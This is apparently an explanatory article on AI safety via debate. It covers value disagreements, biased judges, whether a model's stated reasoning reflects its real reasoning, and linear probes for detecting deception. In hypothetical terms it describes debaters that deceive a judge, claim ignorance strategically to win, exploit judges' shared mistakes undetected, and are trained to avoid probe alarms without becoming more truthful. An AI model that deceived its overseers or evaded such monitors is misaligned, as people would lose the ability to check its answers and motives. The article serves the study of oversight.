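Real questions rarely divide so neatly. Irving and Askell argue that values are entangled with a large number of facts, so developers cannot cleanly separate the two when building a model. In this example, somebody has to decide what counts as a serious injury, and whether an hour lost by an ambulance crew counts the same as an hour lost by a tourist. Both decisions affect the numerical answers to the leaf questions.

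Irving and Askell define the right answer to a value question as the one a person would give with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and an awareness of their own biases. They expect people to disagree even then. An AI system that notices such a disagreement should choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right, or let people deliberate further. They add that inaction is usually, but not always, a safe fallback in the long run. A driver whose brakes have failed can't wait before choosing which way to swerve. The town can't avoid choosing either, because keeping the old limit while it deliberates also affects the people who get hurt.

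A factual test can reveal a flaw in how a judge decides a value question, even when nobody knows the right answer. Irving and Askell describe an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with around 5,000 CVs, some with names that sounded white and some with names that sounded African American. Response rates differed significantly between CVs that were identical except for the name. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people would agree that the answer should not depend on the name. Irving and Askell suggest adding a few steps of debate to such decisions to see whether the difference shrinks. The town could run its own debate twice, exchanging the names of two neighbourhoods the second time. If the verdict changed, the debate would be flawed, whatever the correct value of an hour.

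A judge's prior beliefs seem to matter a lot when no available check can settle the question. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used a language model as its judge and reports that the model's prior beliefs played a significant role on subjective questions.

### What an AI system is trying to do

Suppose an AI system recommends a supplier and gives low prices as the reason. That explanation may be true, or the system may have learned to recommend whatever its users already prefer. Either cause can produce the same recommendation and explanation, so a debate about the supplier wouldn't reveal which one led to the recommendation.

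Asking a model to describe its reasoning is not a reliable check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites earlier findings that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that its written reasoning can leave out factors that biased the answer. The paper's protocol therefore accepts evidence about the claim itself and doesn't try to reconstruct how the model arrived at it.

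Debaters might make more progress if they could see each other's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output. Irving and colleagues, who suggested this in 2018, expected it to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Bob might know that Alice is lying but have no way to show it to a judge who can't read activations.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2020 that debaters should use transparency tools to inspect each other and show the judge what they find. Software could confirm that a set of activations came from a particular debater's network, much as it can confirm that a quote is verbatim, but the judge would still need to know what the activations mean. The debaters could agree on every activation value and still disagree about whether the pattern represents an intention to deceive or just the concept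 of deception, which even an honest debater would need to accuse its opponent of lying.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise a single property from a model's activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes for deception on a version of Meta's Llama model in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). With a threshold that gave false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. They considered this promising but not good enough for a robust defence.

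If one statement in 1,000 in a debate were deceptive, a probe with that accuracy would raise about ten false alarms for every real one. An alarm would therefore not prove a lie to the judge the way a revealed pixel can in the cat-or-dog game.

Training could also make the probe less accurate. If Alice loses whenever the probe raises an alarm, training will favour any change in her network that avoids alarms, whether or not it makes her more truthful. The model in the probe experiment had no such training, so the results don't show how accurate a probe would be on a debater trained against it.

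### Winning by showing that a question is open

If debaters must always choose an answer, they will give confident answers to questions like these. Irving and colleagues therefore propose that a debater should also be able to win by admitting ignorance, but only if it successfully argues that the ignorance is justified.

In their example, two players, Max and Min, take turns choosing a branch of a tree until they reach a number, which Max wants to be high and Min wants to be low. The debate is limited to two moves and is about whether the number will be 4 or less if both play as well as possible.

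- **A tree where the question can be settled.** Min can reply to Max's first move by going to a 4 or a 2, which proves in two moves that the number is 4 or less. The tree also has longer branches, but they don't matter, and nobody can win by claiming ignorance.
- **A tree where it can't.** Max starts towards a long branch. Min can leave this branch only by going to a 10, which is a worse result for Min. If Min stays on it, the two moves run out before the players reach a number. The true value is 5, but nobody can show this in two moves, so Max wins by claiming that the question is too hard for a debate of this length.

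The same approach works for a longer game. Alice claims that 100 moves are too few to find out who wins, then plays to delay the result while Bob plays to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. The possibility of a longer game isn't enough to support her claim. Irving and colleagues mention that professional games of Go very rarely last more than 400 moves, although mathematicians have constructed games with more than 10⁴⁷ moves.

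Arguments in ordinary language have no fixed branches, but Alice can sometimes show that a question is open in a way the judge can check. For the suit, she could present two common definitions and a photograph showing that only one of them is met. For the speed limit, she could show that two values many people in the town place on an hour of time lead to different verdicts. In the holiday example, Irving and colleagues have Alice argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob can refute her by finding an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets.

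Claiming that a question is open may become the easiest way to win. Suppose Alice would win 60% of the time with her best answer, but the judge accepts 80% of claims that a question is open. She will then say the question is open even though she probably knows the answer. If the judge accepts only 10% of such claims, she will do better by guessing, even when nobody could know the answer.

Irving and colleagues note that developers could measure only one of these failures. If debaters claimed ignorance on nearly every question, everyone would notice that the method had become useless. But if Alice confidently answered a question she should have left open, and Bob couldn't win by pointing this out, the debate would look like any other.

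People may not choose "unknown" even when it is offered as an answer. UMA's last ballot on the suit included "Unknown / 50-50", which received 0.02% of the vote. The two sides had just spent a week arguing about what "suit" meant, but a voter who thought the question had no clear answer would have lost money by voting that way.

### Limiting the questions or improving the judges

One response is to use debate only for questions that a reliable check can settle. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* takes this approach with a person who questions a single AI system. The claim must have a definite truth value. The person accepts it only after it has passed enough checks, and rejects it if a check fails or the allowed rounds run out. The paper proves a limit on the probability that the person ever accepts a false claim, whatever the AI system does, provided that someone can say how often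 each check would let a false claim pass.

Rejecting claims that can't be checked protects people from persuasive answers to unanswerable questions, but it can leave them without an answer they need. A person following this protocol would reject both the claim that a town's reservoir will run dry and the claim that it won't, and the town would still have to decide whether to build another. If the town treated a rejected claim as false, its decision would depend on which claim somebody happened to put forward.

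The restriction doesn't remove human error either. Suppose a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, and any mistake causes a true claim to be rejected. Only 67% of true claims would survive 20 checks. The paper makes the same point more generally, saying that more checks protect better against false claims but also give each true claim more chances to fail.

The alternative is to let people judge the questions that no instrument can settle, and to help them judge better. Irving and Askell hope to find, train or assemble "superjudges", like Tetlock's superforecasters. They suggest testing whether practice helps, whether teams do better than individuals, and whether people judge more reliably when debaters must use calm, factual statements. Irving and colleagues add that instructions may matter, since people score higher on some science tests when asked what is known instead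 of what they believe.

Small changes to the format can help too. In an informal trial that Irving and Askell describe, two experts debated whether two classes of computing problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. The lay judge believed the dishonest expert because of a simple misunderstanding of the question, which the honest expert never noticed. In the next trial, the researchers let a judge ask questions during the debate so the experts could correct such misunderstandings.

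Majority votes can make judgments less accurate. If 15 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 79% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 21% of the time. Irving and Askell suspect that debate has a similar threshold, making good judges better and bad judges worse, but they don't know which side of it most people are on.

Researchers have to test judges on questions with known answers, and then hope that judges who do well on those will also do well on questions without them. A judge who can tell which of two physicists is lying, for example, may be no better than anyone else at predicting droughts. Irving and Askell see this reliance on known answers as a central difficulty, because if researchers had a source of truth for the hard questions, they could train AI systems on it directly.

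How much to rely on human judgement should depend on what it stands in for. For the speed limit, the town wants to know how much its people value their time and safety, so asking them is the most direct check. Judging improves here when people understand the facts and the town asks enough people, including those who live on the affected streets. If they are split 55 to 45, the town should be able to see that, and a debater who reports the split should do better than one who claims the question has a single right answer.

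For the reservoir, human judgement is only a substitute for a gauge that nobody can read yet. Judges with a good record on one-year forecasts are probably the best substitute available, but training on their opinions is risky, because a debater could learn to exploit a mistake the judges share and go undetected for thirty years. A developer could train the debaters only on questions that resolve within a year, then use them to inform the town's decision about 2056, along with the judges' probability.

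Neither approach helps much yet with questions about an AI system's motives. Leaving these questions out of debate would exclude one of the things people most need to know about an advanced system. Training judges to answer them would require cases where somebody knows the true motive. Researchers can create such cases by training a hidden goal into a model, but a goal added this way may be easier to find than one that developed on its own.
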